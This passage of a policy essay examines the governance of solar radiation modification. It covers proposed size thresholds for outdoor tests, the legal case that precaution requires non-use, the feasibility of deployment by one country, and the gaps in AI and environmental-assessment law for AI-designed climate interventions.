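Edward Parson and David Keith made the best-known proposal for a size threshold in 2013. They measured size by radiative forcing, averaged over the globe and a year. Governments would declare a moratorium on anything above about 0.01 watts per square metre. Research below about a millionth of a watt per square metre could go ahead under ordinary rules, and governments would decide later about the range in between.

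If a full programme of 2.5 watts per square metre needs 17 million tonnes of particles, the upper limit corresponds to about 70,000 tonnes in the stratosphere and the lower limit to about 7 tonnes. Gruener's proposed first outdoor phase, with 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, would be close to the lower limit if its particles stayed up for a year.

Like ARIA's limits on area, this bound applies whatever goes wrong, but it also restricts what people can learn from a test. According to a formula from MacMynowski and colleagues, a test at the upper limit would need about 58,000 years to give even a rough estimate of its effect on global temperature.

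The limit would have to apply to all projects combined, since 10,000 projects at the lower limit would together reach the upper one. A release could also cause very little forcing and still do local damage, for example if its particles were toxic.

### The argument that precaution means non-use

In November 2026 Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh of the University of Amsterdam and an international group of colleagues published a legal case for non-use of SRM, which the university summarises in *Precaution means non-use* (2026). They argue that states have a legal duty to take care not to cause serious environmental harm, and that this duty includes precaution. Precaution ordinarily restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. For SRM, nobody can obtain that evidence safely, because any programme large enough to provide it would also impose the risks. The group concludes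 that SRM should not be developed, tested outdoors or deployed, but that climate research in general should stay unrestricted.

An earlier statement led by Wewerinke-Singh relies on three recent advisory opinions, by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the International Court of Justice and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The Inter-American Court's opinion reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters, so developers of SRM would have to show that it is safe. Advisory opinions carry great authority but are not binding, and the courts were asked about climate change rather than SRM.

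The claim about evidence is strong for tests of the climate's response but much weaker for local tests of particles. Local tests would impose almost none of the planetary risk, so banning them needs a different justification, such as the fear that they will lead to deployment.

Precaution can also count in favour of SRM. *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle and the Search for Climate Safety* (2025) notes the irony that people first proposed geoengineering as a precaution they hoped never to need. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues reply that the dangers of warming are a reason to cut emissions, and do not justify setting one speculative risk against another. Yet their earlier statement also describes precaution as weighing the harms of both action and inaction. If countries don't cut emissions fast enough, those harms include the warming that follows.

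The COP31 climate conference in Antalya ended in November 2026 without agreement on its main decision, which makes that outcome more likely. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from it, arguing that solar radiation modification (SRM) would hide the warming and make it easier to keep emitting. This fear is reasonable, but legal reasoning about precaution can't establish how governments would behave.

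### Whether research leads to deployment

Ocean iron fertilisation provides partial evidence that research does not have to end in deployment. Scientists ran at least 13 trials at sea between 1993 and 2009, and no large programme followed. Some results were discouraging. Governments also began to restrict commercial projects while the field was still small, which suggests that early rules help prevent deployment.

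Research can make deployment more likely by creating equipment, experts and companies with an interest in it. It can also prevent a harmful deployment by revealing the harm. Suppose that research multiplies the chance of deployment by m, and that it reveals a share d of harmful cases in time for governments to stop. The chance of a harmful deployment falls only if:

m × (1 − d) < 1

If research doubles the chance of deployment, it has to catch more than half of the harmful cases to make a harmful deployment less likely. It might catch that many when the question is known, such as whether a particle destroys ozone. For harms that appear only at full scale, the share it catches, d, is close to zero, so even a small increase in the chance of deployment makes a harmful deployment more likely. The formula leaves out the benefits of a safe programme, which research would also make more likely.

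Nobody has measured m, and it probably depends on who funds the research. A company that needs to sell its product has a stronger reason to play down bad results than a public funder does. This is a reason to keep commercial interests out of early research, and both supporters and opponents of outdoor tests could accept it.

### Hidden work and lost preparation

So far, there is better evidence that bans move work elsewhere than that they drive it out of sight, as critics warn. After Mexico announced its ban, Make Sunsets began launching balloons in Nevada and continued to publicise its launches. Stardust developed its technology largely in private, even though it faced no ban.

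A ban on public funding would probably give private companies a larger share of the work, because universities would comply first. The non-use campaign also wants to remove the market by having governments refuse to grant patents or to deploy anything developed by third parties. This would work only if every likely customer joined.

The critics also fear that the world would be unprepared. Parson, Buck and colleagues (2024) argue that rejecting research in advance would deprive future policymakers of knowledge and capability. Policymakers could use that knowledge to judge another country's plan. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) developed four scenarios for 2036 with more than 250 people. It concludes that states without technical expertise may negotiate from a weaker position, even if they want to prevent deployment. It also recommends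 independent monitoring of the atmosphere, which would be useful to countries on either side. ARIA, which funds outdoor experiments, paid for this work.

The amount of knowledge lost under a non-use agreement depends on what counts as development. Parson and colleagues describe the proposal as a refusal to fund research on solar geoengineering. But the campaign's own wording refers to the development of technologies, so studies of volcanoes and monitoring of the stratosphere could continue, while public money could not pay for a better spray nozzle. AI systems are already running simulations to find the best place to inject particles, and this work falls somewhere between those two cases.

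### Could one country act alone?

*Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) examines who could cool the planet by 1°C by 2050 without help. Such a programme would need 1 to 10 million tonnes of sulphur a year and up to several hundred aircraft of a type that does not yet exist. About ten states have the industry to build these aircraft. Horton and colleagues think only the United States and China are powerful enough to continue despite strong opposition from other countries.

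A very rich person or company might afford the tens of billions of dollars a year that geoengineering would cost. But the few manufacturers capable of building the aircraft depend heavily on their home governments, which could stop them. A researcher featured in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Harvard, November 2026) also finds that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the world's temperature.

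*The Geoengineering Put* reaches a more worrying conclusion, treating deployment by a single country as feasible because the technology is cheap and easy to use. The disagreement is mostly about the main obstacle, since many states could find the money but few could withstand sanctions or threats to their airfields. *The Geoengineering Put* adds that a credible threat to act alone might push other countries into a joint programme, so a vulnerable country could change the climate without flying any aircraft itself.

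Horton and colleagues also chose a demanding scenario, which they do not consider sensible. They excluded programmes that grow over several decades or cool only the poles. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* reports that polar injections could take place at lower altitude with modified aircraft, so more countries could probably carry them out.

Ocean interventions are even easier for a lone actor to carry out. In 2012 a small company spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific off western Canada, hoping to increase salmon and sell carbon credits. Fear of a lone actor is therefore a good reason to finish the London Protocol's rules, but a weak reason to rush research on planetary cooling. The United States is not a party to the protocol either, so those rules would not bind it.

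### Who speaks for the people most exposed

African environment ministers have rejected SAI and called for a non-use mechanism. *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?*, from the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, welcomes this as a precautionary step and argues for broader participation in what follows. Together with the Pacific states' objections in 2024, the ministers' position is the clearest official evidence of what some of the most exposed regions want. Supporters of research can't fairly claim to act on those regions' behalf without addressing it.

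But governments do not represent everyone in their regions. e-mc2.gr's *If geoengineering is ever deployed in a climate emergency, transparency is key* argues for public research led by institutions in the global south, and says that studying the technology does not mean endorsing it. The Degrees Initiative already funds scientists there, on a small scale, to study how SRM might affect their regions.

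The non-use campaign correctly objects that taking part in research does not give a country the power to decide. But a country might want its own scientists to check a foreign plan and also want a veto over it. A non-use agreement would come closer to providing that veto, as long as the states able to deploy SRM joined and stayed in.

### Designs that nobody may carry out

None of the existing rules restricts computation, because a simulation does not affect biodiversity, put anything into the sea or release anything over Florida. Quan and colleagues needed no permission under these rules to train a network to control aerosol, nor did Dubey and colleagues to optimise the cooling of the sea. An AI system could also specify the aircraft, particles and flight schedule for a programme that would be a crime to carry out in some places. The non-use campaign's proposals would restrict some of this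 work through public funding and patents, but not work that a private company does on its own computers.

If outdoor tests remain rare while AI makes new plans very easy to produce, the plans will become more detailed without becoming better tested, and officials might mistake that detail for evidence.

Restricting computer modelling of interventions would be a poor remedy. Scientists use the same models to study volcanoes and ordinary climate change, so inspectors would struggle to tell which runs were forbidden. A restriction would also hinder people looking for faults in someone else's plan. Regulators could more easily exercise control when someone asks for money, a permit or the use of an airfield.

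### AI law and environmental assessment

The EU AI Act largely does not cover AI-designed interventions. Apart from the uses it bans, the act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, including hiring, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure. Software that acts as a safety component in the water supply could qualify, so some reservoir controllers might fall under the act. The high-risk list does not include advice on where to release aerosol. The act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

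The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, such as foreseeable harm to public health or society. Dangerous environmental advice could in principle count, but the accompanying code of practice singles out weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The act also defines serious harm to the environment as a serious incident, which some developers would have to report, but a report after the event is little help if the damage is irreversible.

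California's 2025 law on frontier models covers only catastrophes that arise from weapons, from serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or from a model escaping its developer's control. It would not cover a catastrophe caused by a government following a model's bad advice on cooling the planet.

Environmental assessment law applies to AI-designed projects as it does to any others, but its coverage is incomplete. The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment applies only to listed types of project, and SRM is not one of them. US federal agencies have to assess their own major actions, including many permits, but only for "reasonably foreseeable" effects, which by definition exclude unknown failure modes.

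Some assessment rules deal with ignorance more directly. Where the EU directive applies, developers must report the gaps in their knowledge and the main uncertainties in their forecasts. The developer of an AI-designed dam would therefore have to disclose any variables it knew were missing.

The UN treaty on marine life in international waters goes further. It was due to take effect in January 2026, according to UN Geneva's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025). Its parties must screen planned activities whose effects are "unknown or poorly understood", even if nobody has named a specific harm. If the screening gives reasonable grounds to expect serious damage, a full assessment must follow, though the country responsible for the activity still makes the final decision. Because the duty covers effects on the marine environment, a plan to fertilise the open ocean would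 clearly need screening, but a plan to inject particles into the stratosphere might escape it unless someone first linked it to the sea.
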